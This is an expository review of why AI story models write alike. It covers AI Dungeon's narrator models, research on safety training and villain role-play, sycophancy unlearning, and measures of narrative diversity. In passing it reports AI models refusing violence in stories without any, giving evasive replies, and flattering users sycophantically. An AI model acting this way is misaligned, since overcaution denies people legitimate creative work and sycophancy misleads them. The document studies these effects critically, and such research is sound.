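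MythoMax, a 13-billion-parameter open model tuned for storytelling, then replaced Griffin as the default free model. Players chose its responses 50% more often than Griffin's, according to Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon*. But a reviewer in *Improvements to AI Dungeon Help It Master the Art of Storytelling* found that MythoMax sometimes repeated paragraphs, as Griffin had.

By mid-2026 the menu had about twenty models, and Latitude's guide included advice on the recurring faults of many of them. Nova's characters tend to interview each other. DeepSeek V3 describes the background again in every reply. Latitude attributes this to the model writing one reply at a time and trying to set the scene in each. If so, the cause is specific to interactive stories, since a novelist has to describe a setting only once. Players can reduce the problem by telling the model to keep background details to a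 minimum.

### Narrators that let the player die

Latitude's most direct claim about the cause of sameness, made in *Wayfarer-Large-70B-Llama-3.3*, is that "alignment RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) has trained most models away from darkness, violence and conflict. The company reports hearing "over and over" from players that modern models are too nice and never let them fail or die.

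The complaint is credible because Latitude hears from many players, but complaints can't establish the cause of the problem. Training on human feedback can make a model avoid harm, but it can also make it agreeable, because raters like agreeable answers. Latitude's diagnosis does not distinguish between these two effects. Experiments in which models play villains test part of the claim more directly.

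Latitude's remedy was Wayfarer, a series of models trained on adventures in which things often go badly. To write the adventures, Latitude had one language model narrate and another play. It kept the two "blind to each other's underlying logic", so that the player model could do things the narrator model had not predicted. A single model writing both parts would have access to the narrator's plans and could make the player go along with them.

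The player model played each scenario as five types of player, each with a different start, such as another place or faction, which gave five adventures per scenario. Each adventure ended after about 8,000 tokens or when the main character died. In the finished model, failure is frequent, and being important to the plot doesn't protect a character. In Latitude's sample exchange, the player peers into the darkness, a monster eats them, and the game ends.

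The first Wayfarer started from Mistral's Nemo, a base model that had not been through the human-feedback training that Latitude blames for the kindness. Wayfarer Large started from Meta's Llama 3.3 Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. If human feedback is the main source of the kindness, Nemo should have needed less correction than Llama. Latitude has not published a comparison, and one would be hard to interpret because the models also differ in size and maker.

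Wayfarer has its own sameness. Latitude calls its world "overly pessimistic", and the people in it generally aren't very nice. Players may soon find hostile characters as tiresome as friendly ones. Latitude tells players who want a quieter story to add terms such as "slice of life", but warns that this may not work because the model was trained exclusively to be challenging. Names were apparently a problem too, since Latitude revised the training data for a later version to reduce repetition and make names more diverse.

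Latitude's own descriptions of the other models on its menu suggest that repetitive writing doesn't depend on a model being kind. Players complain that DeepSeek V3 makes characters sarcastic and aggressive, and its stock phrases include ones about a grip hard enough to bruise. Hermes 3 70B is known for refusing violent content, sometimes in stories that contain none, but Latitude also credits it with "fresh narration, and unique storytelling". If these descriptions are accurate, a model can refuse readily and still write inventively, but no one has published counts to support them.

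### Preference tuning against clichés

In May 2025, Latitude released Muse, a model that specialises in relationships and emotion. Featherless' *Muse-12B* (2025) lists one stage of supervised fine-tuning followed by two of DPO, a form of preference tuning. Latitude says that DPO reduced the model's clichés and widened its emotional range.

Latitude then applied the same techniques to Harbinger, a larger model for dangerous adventures. According to Latitude's *Harbinger-24B*, the company first rewrote the training stories to remove common AI clichés, then used DPO with data on users' preferences. Latitude says this reduced clichés and repetitive patterns. One user has since posted a request for a second version "with less repetition".

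This is an unusual use of preference tuning, which can itself narrow a model's answers to a few favourites. If players reject a passage because rain is tapping at the shutters again, DPO makes that phrase less likely. But it also makes any phrase they reliably choose instead more common, and that phrase may become the next cliché. Latitude has not published measurements showing which effect was larger.

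### Changing narrators during play

AI Dungeon also tries to reduce sameness by switching models in the middle of a story. Two options, Dynamic Small for free players and Dynamic Large for subscribers, choose at random among several models. Latitude says this reduces the repetition and loss of quality that come from using a single model. It selects the models using players' feedback and data on engagement and retention, but does not disclose which ones it uses, partly because it keeps experimenting with them.

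An invented example shows why switching might work. Suppose that one model mentions rain in 60% of its passages, a second in 20% and a third in 10%. A player who uses only the first model gets rain in two given passages 36% of the time. If the game picks one of the three at random for each passage, the average falls to 30%, and the chance of rain in both passages falls to 9%. (This ignores the effect of the transcript.)

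Switching between models doesn't remove habits that all of them share. This may be a serious limit, because Thennal and Hatzel found that ten different models wrote similar stories. Each new model is also given the text the others have written, so it can copy their phrases. Even so, Latitude reports that most players who like DeepSeek consider Dynamic DeepSeek, which switches among three versions of DeepSeek, an extreme improvement, though it gives no figures.

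Latitude still gives players plenty of advice on repetition. For Wayfarer, it recommends typing actions and speech often, because the game marks these with a symbol that the model learned to recognise as the player's turn. For Mistral Small 3, an older model, it recommends avoiding both. It advises players of Madness, a model for dark and chaotic stories, to edit every repeated phrase out of the adventure. Repeated text in a transcript encourages further repeats. For Mistral Small, Latitude warns against asking for "creative" or "inventive" writing, which typically produces more clichés.

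The recommended settings for Latitude's own models rely mainly on the presence penalty and keep the frequency penalty at or near zero, so the names of long-running characters are not penalized more each time they appear.

### Voyage

By 2023, Latitude was also working on a game called Heroes, partly because AI Dungeon kept losing track of characters, relationships and players' earlier decisions. The company renamed it Voyage in October 2025 and opened it to everyone on 26 August 2026. Voyage adds rules and character progression. Its World Engine records facts such as inventory, health and relationships separately from the narration.

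A game that stores the lock on a cellar as data can give the model that detail whenever the story returns there. This helps keep the story consistent, which players want, but it doesn't stop the model from describing every cellar in the same words. Latitude has published no measurements of how varied Voyage's stories are. In one playtest, a threatening troll began talking about its marital problems, which could be a sign of invention or another case of the model making a monster too friendly to fight.

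## Safety-trained chatbots and the villains they play

Latitude blames training on human feedback for narrators that are too kind to let a player die. Safety is only one aim of that training, so blaming safety in particular requires separate evidence. Some of the earliest comes from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), in which Facebook researchers compared ways of making a chatbot less offensive and checked whether people still wanted to talk to it. They used BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit threads and then on friendlier conversations written by crowdworkers.

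### Changing the subject

One design left the chatbot as it was and added a classifier that checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If the classifier flagged either one, the program sent a canned response, either an apology beginning "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" or a change of subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, such as Cheetos. The other design, "baked-in" safety, used the classifier only during training. The researchers replaced the reply in each flagged example with a canned one, and the model learned to produce such replies itself.

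To test safety, the researchers took 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot, had each system write the next reply, and asked people whether the reply was acceptable. To test how engaging the chatbots were, they showed judges one conversation with a modified chatbot and one with the original, and asked which chatbot the judges would prefer for a long conversation.

| System | Acceptable replies when provoked | Judges who preferred it to the original |
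|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| Classifier trained on provocations, changes subject | 94.4% | 47% |
| Classifier for sensitive topics, changes subject | 73.3% | 37% |
| Baked-in change of subject | 75.6% | 46% |
| Baked-in apology | not reported | 40% |

Only the 37% and the 40% differ significantly from an even split. Making the chatbot safer therefore did little to reduce its appeal unless it gave a stock apology or avoided whole topics such as politics and religion. The result for avoiding topics is uncertain, because adding a second classifier brought the score back to 50% even though the chatbot changed the subject just as often. Xu and colleagues could not explain this.

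They also varied how much weight training gave to the safety examples. On Reddit threads, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1.5 increased the share of canned replies, which change the subject, from 0.2% to 66%. On friendly conversations, the share never rose above 0.2%. Safety training made the replies much more alike, but mainly where there was something to avoid. A similar filter removed only about 30% of the Reddit training examples, so the model probably also changed the subject in many threads that contained nothing offensive.

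Another experiment suggests how safety work could make stories cheerful. Researchers trained smaller models to write in a requested style. An automatic classifier flagged 16.1% of their replies to Reddit threads as unsafe when no style was requested, 4.9% when the style was "cheerful" and 3.8% when it was "calm". But when people judged replies to provocation, they found 60% of the calm model's replies acceptable, no better than the 62% for a model with no requested style. A developer who used such a classifier to choose training text would therefore favour pleasant text, perhaps without making the model safer when provoked.

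In 2022, Anthropic found that its assistant had learned to give evasive replies to harmful requests because the crowdworkers who rated its answers had rewarded them. Its next method, constitutional AI, had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic wanted the assistant to explain why it objected to a harmful request rather than evade the request.

An explained refusal varies with the request, so it is less repetitive than a fixed apology, but it still stops the story. Dhingra describes a softer alternative called safe completion, in which the model leaves out details that someone could use to do harm but still serves the purpose of the request. If a player has the harbourmaster torture a smuggler, the narrator could skip the torture itself and resume once the smuggler has talked, which would preserve both the plot and the harbourmaster's cruelty.

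### Heroes, egoists and villains

A model can also agree to play a villain and then play him badly. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good characters, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Each model received a character profile, a scene, and an instruction to act as an expert actor.

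A language model then compared the performance with the character's listed traits and gave each inconsistency a severity from 1 to 5. The score was:

score = 5 − 0.5 × (sum of severities) − 0.1 × (worst severity) + 0.15 × (number of turns)

The last term compensates for length, because a longer dialogue has more chances for slips. Suppose the harbourmaster speaks ten times and makes two slips, with severities of 4 and 2. The model scores 5 − 3 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 3.1.

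The average scores across all the models were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The order was the same whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as an actor playing the role. Letting models reason before answering did not help, and villains scored slightly lower with reasoning (2.57) than without it (2.59).

A chatbot's general ability poorly predicted how well it played villains. GLM-4.6 played villains best but ranked tenth on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by people's votes. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning shared first place on Arena but came fourteenth of eighteen at playing villains.

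Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but some of their results fit that explanation poorly. Most of the drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, and the further drop from egoists to villains is only 0.09. If avoiding harm were the main cause, the larger drop should come with characters who set out to hurt people, rather than with selfish but harmless ones, such as an innkeeper who cares only about money. Training a model to be helpful and agreeable could equally explain its trouble with selfish characters.

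The results for individual traits are mixed too. Among villains, hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) characters had the highest penalties, and Yi and colleagues point out that these traits conflict with honesty and helpfulness. Cruel villains had a lower penalty, 3.33, although cruelty is the trait that most obviously conflicts with harmlessness. Loyal characters had a higher penalty than cruel villains at every moral level, including 3.43 among paragons.

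The villains did not always become nicer. In one scene, a scheming fairy queen tries to charm her way into a suspicious king's tower. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which the queen gave away valuable information and the king shoved her. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deception more than open aggression. The queen's mistake also resembles an assistant's habit of volunteering information. Whatever the cause, this makes characters more alike, because a schemer who shouts and threatens is hard to tell from a brute.

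The best evidence that safety training makes chatbots worse at playing villains comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had the highest score of any model for flawed but good characters, 3.37, and its score dropped by about 0.33 from egoists to villains, compared with an average drop of 0.09. A model trained with particular care to avoid harm might well show this pattern. But Qwen3-max scored lowest on villains, and the study did not measure how much safety training any model had received. It tested only finished chatbots, so the link to safety training is an inference.

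### What preference tuning does to a villain

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the cause by testing one model at two stages of training. It first tested five open models on 211 characters, about half of them newly invented, and confirmed that immoral characters scored lower on every model, both in interviews and in scenes with several characters. Whether a character was famous or invented made little consistent difference, which suggests that the problem isn't simply a lack of knowledge about villains.

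They also rewrote profiles to reverse a character's morality. Turning good characters bad lowered scores in multi-character scenes by about 20 points, but turning bad characters good raised them by at most 3.5. With the original profiles, scores for good and bad characters had differed by only 8 or 9 points on the same models. The rewriting itself may therefore have damaged the profiles, for example by making them less coherent, and the 20-point drop probably overstates the effect of morality.

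The comparison of stages used OLMo-3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO. DPO improved overall scores for both moral and immoral characters, but it helped moral characters more, so the gap grew from 4.5 points to 7.6. Faithfulness to the character's profile, the component that changed most, rose slightly for moral characters, from 15.9 to 16.7, and fell by nearly half for immoral ones, from 13.4 to 7.0. A later stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards did not close the gap.

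This is good evidence that preference tuning made OLMo's villains less faithful to their profiles. But the comparison covers DPO as a whole, so it cannot show whether examples about safety or about ordinary helpfulness caused this. Some of the gap also existed before DPO. Jun and colleagues note that immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to write regardless of tuning.

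They then tried to recover the villains without retraining. Their method runs the model twice at each step, once with the full profile and once with the immoral parts removed, and exaggerates the difference:

new score = full-profile score + (full-profile score − cleaned-profile score)

Suppose the harbourmaster, who is hiding stolen cargo, must choose between "lie" and "confess", and his full profile gives them scores of 4 and 4.5, so he confesses. Without the profile's immoral parts, the scores are 2.5 and 5. Adding the difference the immoral parts make to each full-profile score gives 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 for "lie" and 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 for "confess", so he lies.

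On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised immoral characters' faithfulness from 6.4 to 14.4, and on a Mistral model from 15.8 to 24.4. The models evidently still had much of the ability needed to play a villain. The share of villains' lines that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe roughly doubled on both models but stayed below 0.7%, so the improvement in these tests did not require much flagged text. The researchers caution that they judged lines one at a time and would have missed harm that builds up over a long conversation.

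Developers can also protect the player without softening the character. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to an assigned role, includes a lich-king called Lord Malachar who must reject all offers of friendship. He is supposed to remain menacing unless the player uses the safeword "lantern", when the model should calm or pause the scene while staying lightly in character.

### Ten reviews, all of them positive

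Language models also write kindly when nobody is in danger, as in book reviews. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) asked models to review 742 books, up to ten times each, and compared the results with ten human reviews per book from Goodreads. They used a classifier to mark each review as positive or negative. They use "generative monoculture" to mean output that varies less than the human writing a model presumably learned from.

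They reported the share of books with an average score above 0.95. Since each book had ten reviews marked 0 or 1, all ten had to be positive for it to count.

| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, supervised fine-tuning of Llama 2 | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, with human-feedback training | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

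The base model was close to the human reviewers, so the training text can't be the main source of the praise. Post-training is the likely cause, and the increase from Vicuna to Llama 2 Chat suggests that human feedback is responsible. The Vicuna result is harder to interpret because its developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it may have copied the positivity of a model already trained with human feedback.

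Safety training is a less obvious explanation for positive reviews than for villains, since a negative review of a novel poses little danger. Wu and colleagues instead suggest that reward models learn people's preference for positive text, which then spreads to tasks where it doesn't belong. Llama 2 Chat's reviews also seldom touched on a group of topics with keywords such as "rob" and "kill". This pattern is closer to safety, and Wu and colleagues attribute it to human-feedback training too.

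Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person reduced the share of books with only positive reviews from 82% to 58%, still far above the human figure. Raising the temperature narrowed the gap only partly, and at 1.5 with no top-p cutoff, about half of the reviews were too garbled to use. If a model that writes stories has acquired the same preference for positive text, asking for a gloomy narrator may help a little, but many of the endings will probably still be happy.

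### Does safety call for sameness?

Dhingra argues more generally that safety and creative writing conflict. A safe model should refuse a dangerous request however the user words it, including as role-play, so safety training rewards uniform behaviour, while creative writing needs variety. Training for one goal can change everything a model writes, so safety training can make its stories more alike.

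The argument shows how a conflict could arise, but it does not justify the step from uniform decisions to uniform text. A model can refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still give the old woman at the inn a different name each evening. Dhingra makes a similar distinction for computer programs, which may be worded differently as long as they produce the same result. Whether safety training also makes harmless stories more uniform is an empirical question, and Dhingra's framework deliberately leaves out how training and sampling produce variation.

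In one test, more variety made a system less harmful, though still unsafe. Janiak and colleagues had a model write 16 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. On one set of harmful prompts, the chosen answer wrongly complied 88% of the time at temperature 0.1 and 74% of the time at 1.0. At the low temperature, the 16 answers were probably so alike that the reward model had little to choose from.

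### Separating safety from helpfulness

Few studies can show which part of post-training makes stories more alike. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes that research on the side effects of alignment rarely looks at creative writing, and that when it does, it usually compares a base model with one finished assistant.

Dhingra supports the claim that safety objectives homogenize creative writing partly by citing Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), who reported that training on human feedback reduced variety. According to Janiak and colleagues, that study used general instructions from AlpacaFarm and a set of Reddit posts for summarizing. Janiak and colleagues added dedicated safety data in their own experiment. Raters may have marked down some offensive answers in the Kirk data, but the loss of variety after training on it is evidence about preference tuning rather than safety training.

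Janiak and colleagues mixed their safety examples with ordinary ones, so their experiment can't settle the question either. A decisive experiment would make three copies of one supervised model. The first would go through preference tuning on ordinary examples only. The second would get the same examples plus safety examples. The third would get extra ordinary examples in place of the second's safety examples, in equal number, because more training might reduce variety whatever it contained. All three should end up about equally far from the reference model, because Janiak and colleagues saw false refusals rise steeply when reinforcement learning moved their model too far from it.

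Each copy would then write a hundred continuations of the scene at the inn and of many other harmless prompts, and the researchers would compare names, plots, moods and endings. If the copy trained on safety examples varied less than the copy trained on additional ordinary examples, the safety data would be the cause. If those two varied equally, but both less than the supervised model, preference tuning in general would be the better explanation. Adding villains to the prompts would show whether any loss of variety was limited to dark material. The type of safety example also matters, since a model trained on one stock refusal may change differently from one trained on explanations.

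*Data Advisor* (2024) comes close to the decisive experiment in design. It trained versions of a Mistral model with and without safety data and compared their safety and usefulness. Leaving out the safety data lowered scores on two safety tests by 51.5% and 23.0%. Training only on safety data brought safety above 99% but made the model less useful than it had been before training. Training on both safety data and ordinary instructions produced a more useful model than ordinary instructions alone. Safety data therefore need not make a model worse at ordinary tasks, but these results don't show whether it makes stories less varied. Giving these versions harmless story prompts would be an easy way to run much of the decisive experiment.

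Safety examples may also change the style of harmless answers. Janiak and colleagues note that an earlier model, trained by reinforcement learning on the ordinary instructions, had become long-winded, while their own version, which added safety examples, had not. The two models came from different research projects, so other differences between them may explain this.

Another approach is to remove one habit from a finished assistant. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (Ling, Kong and colleagues, 2026) does this with sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinions back. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, collected 400 of its answers, and then trained it to be less likely to give those answers without that instruction. Flattering answers often open with a phrase like "You are absolutely right!", and a model could satisfy the training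 just by dropping the opening, so the researchers gave the first 15 tokens at most a tenth of the weight of the rest.

On one creative-writing test, a judge model preferred the retrained Llama-3-8B to the original 88% of the time, and a retrained Qwen model to its original 70% of the time. With ordinary DPO, both figures stayed near 50%. Scores on a second writing test rose much less, from 40.2 to 42.0 for Llama and from 31.1 to 34.2 for Qwen, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the result suggests that agreeableness can hold back a model's fiction, and a model can be agreeable without being safe. Both tests judged the quality of the writing rather than its variety, so a model could improve on them and still name the old woman Mara in every story.

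## Comparing model stories with human stories: how narrative diversity is measured

A program can easily check whether a narrator calls the old woman Mara in every story by searching for the name. It is harder to tell whether two stories with different character names are essentially the same. Researchers' methods range from counting shared words to asking a judge which plots match. These measures can give opposite results for the same texts, which is one reason researchers disagree about how varied models' stories are.

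### Words and grammar

The simplest measures compare wording. Besides distinct-n, they include BLEU and ROUGE-L, which score two texts by the word sequences they share. BLEU was originally used to grade machine translations, and ROUGE-L to grade summaries.

Suppose one story contains the sentence "The old woman put down her cup". A second has "The old woman put down her knife", which shares five of its six two-word sequences with the first. A third has "A grey-haired lady set aside her mug", which shares none, although it describes the same event as the first. By a simple overlap score, the second sentence would be nearly a repeat of the first, and the third would be new.

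Other measures compare grammar, such as how often each text uses nouns and verbs. "Rain taps the shutters" and "Wolves stalk the harbour" would score as identical because they have the same grammatical pattern. Such measures can detect stylistic habits but would not detect a repeated plot.

*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures with human judgement. Four people read 20 pairs of story passages and judged whether the plot of one appeared in the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the pairs exactly as the people did. Embedding similarity, which compares meanings, reached 0.50, a version of BLEU reached 0.33, and a measure of how much the texts could be compressed reached 0.07. The figures are rough because there were so few pairs, but none of these measures was a good substitute for reading the stories.

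### Average embedding similarity

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two texts' vectors. For a set of stories, researchers usually average the similarity over all pairs.

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but as a simple example, three stories might have the vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (0, 5), each of length 5. The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. For the first two stories, it is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The other two pairs have cosines of 0.80 and 0.60, so the average is 0.79.

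Two sets of stories can have the same average similarity but very different patterns. In one set of ten, every pair might have a similarity of 0.8. In another, nine stories might be near-copies, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another but only 0.4 to the tenth. Both sets average 0.8, but a player would find the second far more repetitive.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to more than 70 models. Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each at temperature 1.0. The prompts came from real chatbot conversations and included requests for mottos and product descriptions. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, reached 0.81.

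Jiang and colleagues also pooled the answers of 25 models and selected the 50 most similar answers to each prompt. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering. Min-p sampling at temperature 2 reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

Jiang and colleagues call this sameness a long-term AI safety risk because people who read such answers every day might begin to think alike. This is a third meaning of "safety", after noncommittal replies and the avoidance of harmful content. Their results do not show whether safety training causes the sameness.

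### Why the score needs a human baseline

A similarity of 0.8 may partly reflect a shared topic, since two strangers who each wrote about a black ship entering a harbour would also produce similar vectors. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers to different prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2. They describe this only as a guide to the scale, because such pairs don't share a topic.

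Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, estimated how much similarity comes simply from answering the same prompt. Using answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, they compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they sorted the answers into ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. The models' answers therefore converge, but less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

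Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two visible groups, rivers and weavers. Labels from a language model showed a river in 90.2% of 2,150 original answers and weaving in 3.3%. The remaining answers contained many rare comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried twelve topics with newer models, and time was among the least varied, so it makes models look more repetitive than a typical topic would.

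Even if 90% of the models' metaphors for time were rivers, that would not prove that models are less varied than people. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often. If only 30% of people chose it, the models would have narrowed the human range. Telling these cases apart requires a human baseline, which is the variety of a matched set of human texts. Such texts have become difficult to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues asked crowdworkers to answer three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

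### Counting different stories

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count distinct answers instead of averaging similarities. They treat two answers as different if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

In six of ten hypothetical stories about the inn, the old woman truthfully describes the black ship. In three, she lies because her son is aboard. In the last, she drowned years ago and is a ghost. The NoveltyBench score is 3 out of 10 because there are three different plots, and changing the woman's name between stories would not affect it.

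A classifier sorts the answers into groups, and it makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the paper's main text, or 71% according to the appendix. It compares each new answer with one random member of each existing group, so a single mistake can merge two plots into one group or split one plot between two.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced an average of 1.76 different answers in ten attempts, and GPT-4o produced 2.88. Both were leading models in early 2025. Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts as a human baseline, and their answers were more varied than those of the three leading models tested on the same prompts. When asked to name a dappled-grey filly, GPT-4o suggested Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist, while the researchers' suggestions included Oolong, Teazle and Greg. The researchers all worked or studied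 at one institution, so their answers probably understate how much people vary. The prompts also include dice rolls and factual questions, so the overall score isn't specific to fiction.

A plain count gives a rare plot as much weight as a common one. The effective number of answers corrects for this by using each answer's share of the total:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

For the ten inn stories, this is 1 / (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.46, or about 2.2. If the three plots were equally common, the result would be exactly 3. The 0.46 is the chance that two stories drawn at random in these proportions have the same plot.

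The result depends on what the researcher counts as an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues used a related formula, based on entropy, that gives rare answers more weight. They applied it to 750 responses in which 15 recent models offered metaphors for time, including 132 that listed several metaphors to choose from. The effective number was 6.23 for all responses, but 1.86 for those that gave only one metaphor. Similarly, a narrator could look varied by listing five possible plots without telling any of them.

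### Checking whether a plot twist recurs

Xu and colleagues built a measure of repeated plot elements. They start with a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station and the policeman tells him to give up. They had GPT-4 write the ending 100 times. None resembled Kafka's. In 50, the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

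The measure, called the Sui Generis score, works on one passage at a time. The researchers cut a story off at an earlier point, have a model continue it 20 times, and ask GPT-4 whether each continuation contains a plot element like the one in the passage. The share that do is the echo rate, p. They repeat this from every earlier cut-off point j and combine the results:

score = − Σ λʲ log pⱼ / Σ λʲ

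Setting λ to 0.9 gives earlier cut-offs slightly more weight, because an element is especially predictable if the model produces it after reading little of the story. Suppose the third passage reveals that the old woman owns the black ship. The model produces this twist in 10% of its continuations after reading only the first passage, and in 50% after reading the first two. The score is (0.9 × 2.30 + 0.81 × 0.69) / 1.71, or about 1.5, and a less predictable twist would score higher.

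The researchers tested 100 stories, half from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts and half plot summaries of television episodes. Human stories scored significantly higher than those by GPT-4 and Llama 3. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations used to score Llama's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 and 1.6 on the two sets, compared with a gap of more than 6 between Llama and the human writers. The two models evidently reused many of the same plot elements.

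Much of a passage's score depends on whether any of the 20 continuations echoes it. With no echoes the score would be infinite, so the method needs a cap, and the highest published scores are 13.82. A single echo lowers the value for that cut-off to 3.00. Xu and colleagues found a related problem when they had GPT-4 write a story by choosing the best-scoring passage out of 100 at each step. The story's score matched those of human stories when they used 20 continuations, but was 6.4 points lower when they used 100.

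The method can also overstate how unique human stories are, because it compares each one only with what models would write, not with what other people would write. If every human writer used the same twist and no model did, each of their stories would look unique.

### Which of two stories is closer to a third?

Thennal D K and Hatzel compared human stories with one another. They took 44 prompts from WritingPrompts, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words. To limit copying, they chose only stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. Two stories were then written for each prompt by each of ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and smaller open models.

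A judge reads a reference story and two candidates, all written for the same prompt, and decides which candidate's narrative is closer to the reference. This is easier than scoring a story for creativity, and it needs no threshold such as 0.8. Two groups of annotators, one in India and one in Nigeria, judged 100 of these triplets and agreed on 86%. The results for the most informative combinations are below.

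| Who wrote the reference | Who wrote the candidates | Annotators' usual choice | Triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Another person; a model | The model (72.7%) | 11 |
| A model | A different model; a person | The other model (91.1%) | 28 |
| A model | The same model; a person | The same model (100%) | 7 |
| A model | The same model; a different model | The same model (88.9%) | 18 |

The researchers covered all 53,240 triplets by having GPT-5 summarize each story's themes, actions and outcomes, then comparing the embeddings of the summaries. This method agreed with the annotators 82% of the time. They measured self-similarity, which is how often the chosen candidate came from the same source as the reference. Self-similarity would be 50% if the source made no difference. It was between 80% and 90% for most models. Kimi K2.5 was lower, at 73.9%, and the lowest model, at 62.6%, was a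 small OLMo trained with supervised fine-tuning but not preference tuning. Self-similarity for humans was 30.8%.

A person's story is usually closer to a model's than to another person's, which can happen if the models' stories sit in the middle of the human range. Suppose the human stories were spread evenly around a circle, with all the models' stories at its centre. Two human stories on opposite sides would be twice as far from each other as from the centre, and two picked at random would be closer to each other than to the centre only a third of the time. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret their results in much this way, as models converging on a generic story that resembles many human stories without covering their range.

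The 30.8% depends on which models the human stories were compared with. When GPT-5 judged the triplets directly and the researchers kept only its most confident choices, human self-similarity was 6.8% against the leading models and 50.0% against small OLMo models. The human stories came from the same collection both times, so the difference reflects how close the models' stories were to the human ones.

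The human figure also compares two different people, while the model figure compares two runs of the same model. One novelist writing twice from the same prompt might also repeat themselves. It is fairer to compare two people with two different models, and there too, annotators found the models' stories closer to each other than to a human story 91% of the time. This result comes from only 28 triplets, but the automated results follow the same pattern, which makes this comparison the best evidence that models' stories vary less than human ones.

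### Asking for a different story

Thennal D K and Hatzel then tried two common remedies, running the small OLMo models at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and with several top-p settings. Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature mattered only for the model without preference tuning, whose self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9%. Even then, its stories were rarely closer to a human story than to another model's. The experiment stopped at the ordinary temperature of 1.0, so it doesn't show what higher temperatures would do.

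Their other remedy was to have the models take turns writing, showing each one all the earlier stories in its group and telling it to write something as different as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories remained much closer to one another than to human stories.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a similar request. When they kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models roughly matched the variety of the human group over eight answers. The tasks probably explain part of the difference, since it is easier to think of an eighth name for a horse than an eighth plot for the same premise. The measures also differ, because a triplet records only which story is closer, not by how much. If the distance between the models' stories doubled from 1 to 2 while every human story stayed at a distance of 3, the judge would make the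 same choices, even though a player might enjoy the change.

Schaeffer and colleagues found mixed results for metaphors. Telling a model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one embedding-based measure of variety, and the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, so much of the gain may have been in wording.

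### Does variety count if the stories are bad?

Random words are extremely varied and make useless stories. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count a difference between two stories only to the extent that both are good:

difference = quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2. Their difference score is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.07. If an assistant's stories have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6, their difference score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.26. The assistant's score is over three times as high, even though its stories are much more similar to each other.

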